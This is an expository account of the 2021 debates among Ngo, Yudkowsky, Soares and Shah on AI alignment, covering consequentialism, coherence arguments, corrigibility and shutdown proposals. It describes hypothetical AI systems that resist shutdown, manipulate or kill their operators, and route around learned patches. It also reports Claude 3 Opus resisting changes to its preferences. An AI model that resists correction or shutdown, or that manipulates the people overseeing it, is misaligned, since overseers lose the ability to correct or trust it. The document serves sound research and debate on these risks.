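Ngo then suggested that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as maximizing paperclips. If developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of data, he expected it to become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought obedience that strong would be a pretty good start. Yudkowsky replied that training hard on one thing produces a mind that pursues things correlated with it, as evolution did when it selected for genetic fitness. Ngo knew one version of this worry,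 in which the AI learns to do whatever people rate highly instead of what they want.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason for thinking paperclips would be easier to train. He asked why, if rules worked as well as goals, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He argued that because the world is complicated, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and a rulebook would need an impossible number of specific instructions to achieve the same results. Ngo accepted this but said he was asking about high-level goals. He thought a mind could pursue obedience flexibly, without a rulebook, and did not see why that should be less natural than pursuing paperclips. They stopped there because it was late at night for Ngo.

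Tallinn commented a few hours later that he thought people prefer others to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to trust, and that people willingly accept some loss of competence in return.

### Where the danger lies

On 8 September Ngo tried to find out where in a mind consequentialist reasoning happens. He and Yudkowsky discussed a cat that catches mice from many different starting positions. Yudkowsky said no single part of its brain has to be running a search at the time, because each earlier failure slightly adjusted many parts until together they tended to catch the mouse. They agreed that the visual cortex mostly recognizes patterns. Ngo asked why a planning system could not work the same way and output plans without being consequentialist about which ones it chose.

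Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet. A plan is a path through time to some outcome, he said, so a plan that works is consequentialist wherever it comes from. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but if killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. He later told Ngo that the danger lay in "the work you're trying to do" rather than in how it was done. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later post about the same puzzle, attributes the problem to the difficulty of searching for a powerful plan rather than to the AI that makes the decisions.

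Ngo's counterexample was a planner that answers only hypothetical questions. It receives a description of a situation and a goal, and it writes a plan for reaching that goal, even if nobody is in that situation. He thought this differed from an agent trying to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner made sense and would be somewhat safer, but he saw several problems:

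- Training on hypothetical questions might produce an AI that is not concerned only with hypothetical questions.
- A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to the people who read it in the real one.
- Somebody could describe the actual world to the planner and receive a dangerous plan for it, without changing anything inside the system.

Soares said that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was one, but said a single line of code outside the planner would remove it. In his written summary, Ngo maintained that the planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, since it does not choose its words to achieve anything. The distinction matters somewhat, because a planner like this has no reason to trick people into adopting its plans. But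 that is less protection for people who follow a plan they cannot check.

Ngo didn't think an AI would cleanly separate solving a problem from manipulating the people who carry out the solution, but he thought training might lead it to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulation. Developers might, for instance, allow it to output only a short, high-level description of each plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. The share would have to be so small that it never finished the thought. He said he could easily write a perfectly safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but a short plan that actually worked would be hard to find, and an AI able to find it would still have to understand and steer through a complicated reality.

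Yudkowsky's reply shows that a small share of effort is not a safety margin, but it does not show that training cannot push the share close to zero, and he didn't claim that it did. When Ngo summarized him as saying that no training regime would produce the 99% planner, he narrowed this to the regimes that people come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was therefore about what gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use to train neural networks, is likely to find first. Experiments could provide evidence about that, but neither man had any to offer.

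Ngo agreed that, in the limit of advanced capabilities, people can't say much about how an AI does its work and have to reason from the work itself. But he was talking about AI only somewhat beyond human ability, and he thought how such systems worked could still make a difference.

Soares tried to restate the argument in notes dated 12 September. He described a start-up plan that would succeed almost every time anyone followed it. The plan would have to include ways of dealing with competitors, perhaps even superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting their psychological weak points. It would be alarming no matter who or what had written it.

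Soares compared an effective plan to a laser that has to reach a small, distant target, refocusing in fog and correcting for mirrors along the way. Shutting the AI down scatters the beam, and changing its goal puts a mirror in the beam's path. People want the plan to correct for every disturbance except these. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy and said it conveyed why corrigibility runs against the nature of a system that generates powerful plans. It also partly answers Ngo's question about obedience, because a paperclip goal requires no such exception. Soares did not think the exception was impossible, but he did not expect developers to get it without extra work.

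### The cruxes they named

The participants looked for cruxes during the discussion, and Soares kept looking for them in his notes and after a further conversation on 4 October.

| Question | Who raised it, and when |
|---|---|
| Can AI do alignment research before it is dangerous? | Ngo called this a crux for him, 5 September |
| Will an AI capable of a pivotal act steer the future by default? | Soares, 5 September; Ngo agreed for some pivotal acts, including alignment research |
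| Can people save the world with less dangerous uses of AI? | Yudkowsky called this a big crux for him, 5 September |
| How far above human level does a pivotal act lie? | Ngo and Yudkowsky each suspected that it explained some of their disagreement, 8 September |
| Does designing nanotechnology differ in kind from protein folding? | Ngo asked, and Yudkowsky called it potentially a crux for him, 8 September |
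| Will AI built from shallow patterns be enough? | Soares, 12 September |
| Is "deep generality" a useful concept, and does it quickly make AI dangerous? | Soares, 4 October |
| How easily can politics or safe AI end the period of greatest risk? | Soares, 4 October |

Ngo argued that people raised in different cultures differ greatly in their goals, their reasoning and the rules they observe. He thought an AI slightly more capable than people might vary just as much, and that developers could push it in directions they liked. Yudkowsky thought such variation already starts to fade among the most capable people. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who had political opinions as well as technical interests and helped develop the theory of utility functions.

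Yudkowsky didn't think an AI barely smarter than a human could perform a pivotal act. If it could, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it themselves. Ngo suggested using AI to monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. He also suggested using it to frighten world leaders into slowing down by producing evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept enough monitoring, and that sufficiently compelling arguments amounted to superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst thing to try to align.

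### Ngo's written case

On 25 September Ngo set out his position in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began with chess, Go and protein folding, which AI had mastered with far less generality than people had expected. He predicted that AI would likewise surpass humans at theorem proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research before anyone built AGI.

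Ngo thought there was a continuous range between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorize more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and so gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared, so he deserved less credit for their success fitting his new view. Yudkowsky agreed that memorizing more patterns requires deeper understanding, but doubted that designs like GPT's could reach human depth that way.

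Ngo also imagined an AI that had learned only to answer questions and did so as well as a human. He thought getting it to act effectively in the world would be more like teaching a chimpanzee science than teaching an adult a new subject. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted this because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than doing science and surviving among chimpanzees. Yudkowsky asked which limited set of questions would be enough to save the world without producing a dangerous system.

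Ngo worried most about catastrophe from AI that developers reward for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He expected such AI to be a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. He thought AI trained on limited tasks would have changed the situation by then. Yudkowsky disagreed that good environments are hard to build, since setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

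The document ended with a discussion of politics. Ngo guessed that the United States and China could stop other countries from leading in AI with about as much competent effort as the world had put into banning chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought it would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, because AI is profitable and former allies would have to give it up. Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, but pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which shifted Yudkowsky's view somewhat.

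Ngo expected governments to put about as much effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID. He concluded that the measures he had in mind would need too much effort to justify his initial optimism about governance, and he now thought the risk from AI was higher. But he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected, so the debate moved him towards Yudkowsky's conclusion mostly for other reasons.

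### Protein folding and nanotechnology

Ngo saw AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a powerful scientific tool with no ambitions. On 8 September he had asked how designing nanotechnology differs from what AlphaFold 2 does. Yudkowsky said that if the two required the same kind of thinking, people might be able to design nanomachines safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He did not believe this, but he counted it among the more plausible miracles.

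Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question on 4 October. Yudkowsky said that inventing nanotechnology would require new concepts, new ways of representing problems, and decisions about which questions to ask. An AI would have to do this in unfamiliar areas where it would be impractical to simulate a billion training examples. AlphaFold had neither the concepts nor any means of inventing them. He asked why a system that could do all this would not also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

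Ngo found this fairly persuasive. He still expected people to find clever ways of combining narrow systems, for instance by training one to supply the simulations another needed. Yudkowsky objected that if there is too little data to train the first system, there is also too little to train a second to generate more. Ngo said the discussion made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in ability. It also made him expect AGI to arrive later, which would leave more time to use narrow AI. He wasn't sure how much of his reaction came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

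Yudkowsky said he would be surprised to discover that an AI could be a skilful scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, without ever learning anything deep. But he could not absolutely rule it out.

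## September to November 2021: coherence arguments and the demand for predictions

Near the end of the 8 September conversation, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he seemed to be repeating an old mistake. In 2008 Yudkowsky had stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and each improved version does the same. AI had since become much more capable without doing this. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was now deferring too much to another abstract idea, consequentialism. Soares suspected this was an important part of the disagreement and suggested it as the next topic.

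When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, they therefore spent much of their time on whether Yudkowsky's confidence in his theory was justified. Yudkowsky did not think he had been wrong about self-improvement itself. He had argued in 2008 that it could take an AI far beyond human level, but a duller method, training on thousands of specialized chips, produced powerful AI first. He compared this to a start-up that plans for a million users and fails because it can't hire enough programmers. Ngo replied that the 2008 argument had relied on the unstated assumption that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Ngo concluded that another surprise before AGI could make consequentialism less relevant too.

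Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for surprises by telling people to watch for a miracle. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with a negligible chance. Yudkowsky put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how much they disagreed about how AI would think.

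### The money pump

Yudkowsky's confidence rested partly on coherence, which means that an agent's choices are consistent enough that it does not trade in circles and lose what it values. Philosophers call such a losing cycle a money pump. Suppose an agent will give five apples for two oranges, and will also give two oranges for four apples. Anyone who makes both trades with it gains an apple. If the agent starts with 20 apples, after 16 rounds it has four, too few to trade again.

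The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 2.5 apples, and the second only if an orange is worth at most 2. An agent that consistently valued an orange at 2.2 apples would refuse both. A utility function assigns consistent values like this to every outcome.

Bets work similarly. Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It has spent $1.20 and will get back one dollar whatever the weather. To avoid such losses, it has to give possible futures weights that work like probabilities and so add up to one. Averaging the values of those futures with these weights gives expected utility, the score that the agent in the shutdown problem maximized.

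In a discussion with Ngo on 8 September, Yudkowsky had argued that training an AI on difficult tasks removes losses like the one with the apples, because different parts of its thinking have to stop undoing each other's work. In his view, each correction is small, but together they make the AI behave more like something that maximizes expected utility, even if no part of it calculates a utility. He compared this to a long proof in arithmetic, which nobody can check against every number but whose conclusion holds for all of them if each step is valid.

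In his notes of 12 September, Soares added that if someone forced a large language model of the time to write a detailed plan for saving the world, he would expect the plan to fail, partly because some of its actions would work against others. He thought a plan succeeds to the extent that its parts work together, and that this amounts to what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. The mathematics does not determine which goal the parts serve, so training could make an AI more effective without making its goal better.

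### "Homework exercises"

On 14 September Ngo asked what a human's utility function would assign values to. Yudkowsky answered that to understand utility as he did, Ngo would need "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One exercise might be to take agents whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility and work out, a few dozen times, how to pump money from them. Yudkowsky said he had needed several examples himself, because human intelligence and evolution had not been enough to give him a general idea of optimization. He grasped it while writing a story about a time machine whose loop had to be consistent. In the story, the machine's builders died because they would otherwise have interfered.

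Ngo suggested an agent that turns down money because of its honour. Yudkowsky treated honour as something that might itself help steer the agent towards an outcome. Ngo objected that people often don't think of their principles this way, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky replied that people are bad at seeing the structure of their own thinking.

He may be right about people, but his answer makes the theory harder to test, because an agent that takes the money is pursuing an outcome and one that refuses it may be too. Neither choice is evidence for the theory unless somebody specifies in advance which refusals would count against it.

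### What the theory predicts

Ngo asked for successful predictions that people had made using expected utility. He warned that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and said that testing it on new facts was about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions were so basic that people had already made them by common sense. He said that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act accordingly. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, he argued, they look for another way that avoids the regulation. This human version of the nearest unblocked strategy was the closest he came in this exchange to connecting the theory to the failure of patches.

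He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Evolution explains why organisms enjoy sex instead of rolling down hills, though a sceptic may call the prediction too obvious to count. Ngo agreed that a theory gains some support from fitting known facts, but noted that evolution had also led to new predictions. People had misapplied evolutionary psychology often enough that he wanted new predictions before trusting a particular use of it.

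Yudkowsky offered one prediction about AI, that a large network trained until it solved many unfamiliar problems would tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood and use the results to divide its resources between competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimizers to learn from, natural selection and humans. Ngo thought this made it more worrying that nobody had used the theory to discover anything new about either. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but he seemed to think it was unrealistic to expect them.

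Yudkowsky denied that he was treating the theory as certain. He said that if it were as secure as thermodynamics, he would simply tell people their proposals were impossible, as he would with a perpetual motion machine. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person still has to guess which way is north, but without the confidence of someone holding a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory implying they were lost mattered. Soares called this a possible "meta-crux", a disagreement about what conclusions people may draw from what evidence.

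Yudkowsky also thought people made this demand selectively. He asked whether Ngo had looked for detailed predictions in Christiano's essay arguing that powerful AI would arrive gradually, much of which explained why its theories need not fit the history of human evolution. The complaint is reasonable, but it lowers confidence in Christiano's view without raising confidence in Yudkowsky's.

Ngo had more success when he asked for forecasts about technology. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively humanlike conversations. Ngo had expected something more advanced. Yudkowsky also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. In November he withdrew "expect" and suggested he merely would not be surprised. Companies have since sold both AI companions and rides in driverless taxis.

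These forecasts barely test the coherence arguments, because Yudkowsky did not derive them from those arguments. He pointed out that in 2014 he had not foreseen that AI would master Go two years later, even though the rules of Go are completely known. He claimed more firmly that the first AI able to make two strawberries identical at the cellular level, though not the molecular level, would be dangerous enough to end the world. That claim can be tested directly only by building such an AI.

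### Calculus, gravity and reflexivity

After MIRI published the log, the argument continued in public comments, two of which Bensinger reprinted at the start of Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity describes the world, and astronomers used it to predict Neptune's existence, whereas probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote that the useful question is how anyone knows that the planets behave as a particular piece of calculus describes. It would be a mistake to ask Newton to show that calculus was impressive enough to deserve to predict the planets.

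Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the idea made sense at all. To him, Yudkowsky saying that something followed from consequentialism was much like the investor George Soros saying that it followed from reflexivity, Soros's theory that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. Ngo thought such theories were too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. He would have preferred a full explanation of consequentialism, and asked for surprising predictions only because Yudkowsky found it so hard to explain. He agreed that nobody should question calculus this way, but only because its application to moving bodies is so clearly defined.

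Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, but he still needs evidence that a trained AI resembles the agent in the mathematics. Similarly, 2 + 2 = 4 does not prove that adding two drops of water to two others makes four drops. Yudkowsky said he could not easily explain the link between the mathematics and a trained AI.

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a test on bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, and it wastes energy if it does both at once. Wentworth predicted that biologists could assign a value to each substance in a cell's metabolism so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He expected some exceptions, but said that an exception with no hidden benefit to the cell would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed this as the kind of prediction he had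 wanted, and thought more such predictions would help people understand Yudkowsky. A successful test would be evidence about cells that evolution has refined for billions of years, and only indirect evidence about neural networks.

### Whether the mathematics supports the conclusion

Shah and Ngo had questioned the coherence argument before 2021. In Yudkowsky's summary, strong enough optimization should remove every inconsistency that harms an agent's own goals and that people could easily work out, so nobody should be able to predict one in a highly capable agent. Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour can count as maximizing some utility function. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches and 0 to every other. Likewise, the agent that lost 16 apples has lost nothing it cares about if it values trading. In February 2019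 Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right, though he thought the question was more complicated than Shah had made it.

The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the AI values, such as that it cares about results that take scarce resources to achieve. Yudkowsky replied along these lines on 8 September, saying that a planner with no preference among outcomes would lie on the ground and twitch at random. Developers would not keep such a system, because they reward AI for getting things done. But this reply depends on what training rewards and what AI learns from it, and theorems about consistent choice cannot settle those questions. By November 2021, Shah had accepted that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, and he based his optimism on other grounds.

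In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems*. He wrote that people in AI safety had claimed for about fifteen years that theorems show an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and he argued that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility, but not that an agent violating an axiom will lose anything.

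One of these axioms, completeness, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If it is indifferent, adding $10 to the mountain holiday would make it prefer the mountains. If its preferences are incomplete, it may still have no preference between the two holidays, even though it prefers the mountains with $10 to the mountains without.

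This agent can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the mountains and $10 for the sea, then swap the sea for the mountains alone, and so lose $10. The rule allows the first swap but not the second, and the agent never has to rank the mountains against the sea.

One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, one could claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley answered that he had used *There are no coherence theorems* to refute a particular claim, whatever people called the theorems. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states that claim more precisely as the idea that only a utility maximizer can avoid using a strategy in a game that some other strategy beats. It aims to disprove this in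 general, then looks for narrower versions that might be true.

Later in 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences can often do better, by its own standards, if it commits in advance to filling some of the gaps. If so, training might remove the gaps even though nobody can pump money from the agent. Thornley's argument refutes the claim that every agent must maximize utility or lose, but it doesn't settle what training tends to produce.

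### Using incomplete preferences to allow shutdown

From 2024 Thornley tried to use these gaps. He proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, while keeping ordinary preferences between outcomes in which they run equally long. In the 2015 shutdown example, an ordinary maximizer gives up 1 point to disable its off switch. Thornley's agent compares the cases in which it keeps running. It gets 10 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. The longer run does not make up for the lost point, because the agent does not prefer running longer.

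In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train this, using simple agents that collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. An agent received less reward if it kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs at random, while still collecting coins effectively in both. In 2025, Thornley proved that agents with such preferences, given some further conditions, ignore how likely each length of run is when they make decisions. The grid experiments are much simpler than the tasks Yudkowsky had in mind. In those tasks, a longer run may help an AI succeed, so training may teach it to prefer longer runs.

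Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI whose only goal is to remain correctable by particular people has no other goal to protect, so becoming more coherent should make it more corrigible. Its plans would not need the exception Soares described with his laser comparison. Harms also tried to define the goal mathematically. In 2025 he reported serious flaws in that work, though he still thought the general approach was promising. Developers would also need a way to train an AI to have this goal rather than one that produces the same behaviour only during training.

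## November 2021: Shah and Yudkowsky on patches learned in safe settings

Shah gave his other reasons for optimism in the email of 6 November 2021 that contained his draft summary. He thought some precautions, such as having an AI describe plans without carrying them out, would raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes lethal, perhaps beyond what a pivotal act requires. He also saw a reasonable chance that the AI would plan toward a good enough goal without much effort from its developers. And he expected people to agree not to run some of the riskiest systems. In the chats that followed, Shah and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the AI's goal.

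Yudkowsky began by complaining that optimists stay vague. He said they picture a helpful AI supplying recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Shah answered with specific tasks. An AI could label the parts of another network in words or pictures that people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could then use for training or testing.

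Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and wanted to try some. But he expected that better inspection tools would give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them and no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that training on the bad inputs does change the AI. They then discussed what this kind of training changes, which determines whether it would help.

### The scaled-up MuZero

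Shah asked for an equally specific story of disaster. In Yudkowsky's story, developers train a system similar to MuZero, which learns a model of a game by playing it and uses the model to plan its moves. They train theirs on a much larger scale, using video games, text, images, randomly generated puzzles and simple tasks with robots and webcams. The system starts trying to manipulate people while the developers are debating whether to let it trade stocks.

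When Shah asked what had caused this, Yudkowsky said that the games had improved the system's planning, while hundreds of terabytes of web text had taught it about the people who write such text. In his account, the system then noticed that some of its real-world tasks involved those people and planned how to influence them. He saw this as extending an ability it already had. To play *Super Mario Bros.*, the system has to learn how Goombas, the game's mushroom-shaped enemies, affect what happens on the screen. People are more complicated and make their own plans, but the system would take account of them for the same reason. Shah thought this would happen eventually, though perhaps not as quickly as Yudkowsky believed.

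They then added the training Shah had proposed, in which users rate the system's replies to tweets and emails. Yudkowsky called such settings "weak-safe" because the AI is too weak to do much damage or to fool the people rating it. A pivotal act would take the AI far outside those settings. He thought replying to emails differs from building nanosystems much more than two video games differ from each other. The AI's thinking would also have changed, so any restraints it had learned on its thinking would be operating in unfamiliar conditions.

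Shah agreed about the distance but disagreed about what it implied. He saw no particular reason to expect the AI to be safe, but no great reason to expect it to be unsafe either. He reminded Yudkowsky of the comparison with cars, saying that nobody should expect a robot to drive red cars badly just because it trained only on blue ones. Good behaviour learned from emails might carry over in the same way, if what people want is natural enough for the AI to pick up.

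Yudkowsky accepted that abilities can carry over to very different settings, since humans evolved on the savannah and can work in space. But he wrote, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." If he is right, the AI in the story will plan as well in the new setting as it did in the old one, but will no longer hold back.

He believed this partly because neither MIRI nor the outsiders at its workshops had found a way to make an AI both coherent and willing to let people shut it down. Soares added that MIRI had tried many more ideas than the one in its 2015 paper, hoping to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was superficial, and had failed. These failures are some evidence that corrigibility is hard to write down as a goal, but weaker evidence that it is hard to train, since training does not require anyone to write the goal down.

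*Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a follow-up from September 2025, mentions a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. The follow-up says well-informed people had expected this since the 2000s. A commenter disputed whether the result supports MIRI's more specific beliefs about corrigibility.

### Two purposes of corrigibility

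Shah doubted that corrigibility conflicts with good planning. His counterexample was CIRL, a game in which a robot learns what a human wants. The robot maximizes expected utility, yet it asks questions and accepts corrections while it is uncertain. It eventually stops listening, but Shah didn't see why it wouldn't have learned what people actually want by then.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody has or will have a rule for interpreting human behaviour that would lead an AI to the right goal. If developers had one, they would not need corrigibility, because the AI could ignore everyone and still do the right thing. Without one, a CIRL robot's early behaviour would be misleading. While weak, it would grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, because the goal it is trying to learn probably favours that over letting them fall. As it became stronger, it would find options that it valued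 far more and that people would not want at all. Yudkowsky said that if he woke up in an alien world, he too would ask questions and avoid irreversible actions, even though he is not corrigible.

Soares then said that corrigibility is for surviving a civilization's failure to do the job right on the first try. Shah instead wanted it to let developers build an AI that works out what people want, so that they would not have to specify the outcome themselves. He called this "dialing in on goodness." Yudkowsky objected to this use of the term. He said that he had introduced the concept and meant by it whatever would keep a system from wanting to kill people after they had built it slightly wrong.

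On 7 November Soares offered three checks on whether they now understood each other:

- A young, weak AI might accept corrections because it is corrigible. It might also be pursuing goodness without being corrigible, or pursuing something else and calculating that resistance would risk a shutdown.
- CIRL is not corrigible, because the robot does not accept corrections once it is old and strong.
- A corrigible AI would allow for flaws in its own understanding of people. It would not scan someone's brain and then disregard their objections, and it would let people alter it even when it predicted that they were making a big mistake by their own standards.

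The first check matters most for patches, because the three AIs it describes would all behave well in a weak-safe setting. Shah accepted the first two checks and found the third somewhat vague but recognizably about the same thing.

Shah still wanted to defend a narrower claim, that an AI can ask useful questions, avoid irreversible mistakes and choose clearly good actions while it learns more, without being incoherent. Ngo pointed out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*, could be described in much the same way. It sends out scouts and plays cautiously while it is unsure how to win. Shah agreed, and said he had not meant to claim anything clever. Yudkowsky had written about a similar idea in 2001 and thought it was hard for other reasons. They all agreed that an AI can maximize expected utility while learning what it should do.

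Soares thought the larger problem was how to point powerful thinking in any direction at all. He asked Shah to describe this problem as MIRI saw it. Shah answered that developers cannot train an AI directly on what people really want, because nobody can write that down. He added that even if they could, the AI might learn a different goal that matched those wants only during training. Soares called this answer passable but incomplete.

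Yudkowsky did not find Shah's distinction especially useful. His own list of ideas included penalizing an AI in training for large effects, and writing code to detect when its internal activity goes outside the range seen in training. He argued that people could say only the penalty helps them refine the AI's goal, or that the detector does too because it keeps them alive while they refine it.

### What "the plan is dangerous" meant

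In September Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a powerful plan is dangerous even if the system that writes it never carries it out. Shah asked whether this meant that a much smarter Shah or Yudkowsky would be unable to write a plan for improving an alien civilization while still accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said he would be able to but would not be motivated to. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about the Babyeaters, baby-eating aliens in his fiction. He said he could help them corrigibly for a large enough bribe, but otherwise would not want to, because he would rather they stopped eating babies.

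Shah wrote afterwards that he had misunderstood Yudkowsky. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan capable of building nanosystems is dangerous whoever writes it, which seemed obviously false if the writer has good motives. He now took Yudkowsky to mean that reading the plan would not make people safer, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose one that convinces its readers and still kills them. He had also believed Yudkowsky thought learning what is good was incompatible with expected utility. He now understood that Yudkowsky expected this approach to fail, like most other proposals, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the intended target.

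Yudkowsky did not confirm Shah's reading of the remark about plans. That reading fits poorly with the start-up plan Soares had described in September, because that plan would be alarming no matter who had written it. But Soares told Shah on 7 November that if somebody had a powerful system that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly, most of the problem would be solved. On that view, the danger comes from the planner's motives and so depends on which motives training produces.

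### Why planning might carry over further than values

Soares gave a reason to expect training to improve planning more reliably than values. He said that ways of thinking that help with many kinds of task are latent in the tasks themselves, and that training pushes the AI toward them "day in and day out." In the MuZero story, for example, games, puzzles and robot tasks all reward a system for foreseeing obstacles and finding ways around them, but none requires it to care about people. Soares also thought that the values people want have no simple boundary, and that training connects to them much less directly.

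Shah replied that many human values are latent in text on the internet, and that training on human ratings is not very far removed from values. Soares did not respond to this. Shah's reply is a good answer to any claim that the system would not know what people value, since the system reads hundreds of terabytes of their writing. But Soares's argument was about what would guide the AI's plans, and a system can know what people value without sharing those values, as a con artist does. Ratings influence what guides the AI's plans only in the situations that people rate.

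### The Murphy bias

Shah was most confused by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. He could usually agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving a given problem, but he could not see why leaving it unsolved made death nearly certain. One explanation, which he called uncharitable and did not believe, was that they had a "Murphy bias" and assumed the worst would happen unless somebody had an ironclad argument that it would not. He had looked for equally strong arguments for doom and kept finding replies to them. To the argument that human values are complicated, he replied that a superintelligence will know about them, so pointing it towards them may not take much more information. To the argument that relying on good behaviour to generalize amounts to praying, he replied that it may in fact generalize.

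Yudkowsky answered that when people describe what they expect to happen, they usually describe the best case, and that reality is often worse than their worst case. He gave the example of rockets, which can explode without any unusual engineering mistake because the heat and strain are large compared with what their materials can bear. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, they do not usually find that it held up better than they expected. He also mentioned the "security mindset," the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's term for asking how a system could be broken instead of how it could succeed. Yudkowsky thought it was rare even among computer security researchers. He concluded that forecasters should be pessimistic enough for good surprises to be as common as bad ones.

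Yudkowsky expected alignment researchers to become more pessimistic as their ideas failed, as start-up founders do. Shah offered to bet on this, but withdrew the offer when he realized that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone. Yudkowsky compared himself to a time traveller from a world where the early hopes had failed. In the comments on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, the LessWrong version of the log, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that passages like this sway readers with a survivor's imagined testimony, which is not evidence.

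If aligning AI is like building rockets, there is reason to expect a first attempt to fail, but Shah was asking how anyone knows that the two are alike. Soares suggested that optimists do not find it obvious that alignment is one of the cases where things go badly. He said that many problems turn out to be easy, and that people forget them because somebody solves them quickly. Shah wondered whether the real crux was how much people can learn from weaker systems that they can still control.

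### Goombas and people

On 13 November Shah returned to the scaled-up MuZero and asked how it would go from harmless to hostile. Yudkowsky said that no such change was necessary. The system would remove people from its surroundings because they were in the way of its goal, just as it stomps on a Goomba. It would only have to learn what a person is. He thought the better question was what patches it might learn against stomping on Goombas in a weak setting, and how those patches would fail to extend to people.

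Neither man described such a patch in detail, but it might work like this. Developers lower the system's score each time it stomps on a Goomba, and it stops by learning to jump over anything that looks like one. It still searches for ways past any obstacle to its goal. Outside the game, those obstacles include people, and what it learned about Goombas does not apply to them. In the drug story, programmers write a prohibition and the AI finds a way around it. Here the patch comes from training, which can produce any patch that works on the examples, including one that never covered people.

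Shah accepted the argument for a system with a misaligned goal, but he wanted to know which goal it would have and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky could say only that the goal would be something that happened to correlate fairly well with high scores in training. He didn't think he could have predicted humans from the criterion that natural selection applied to their ancestors. He offered to invent details, but Shah thought they would not change his mind much. Shah agreed that the lack of a good story about what will go wrong does not mean people are safe. Yudkowsky hoped that Redwood Research, which planned to train a language model to avoid violence, might find out what the model had really learned.

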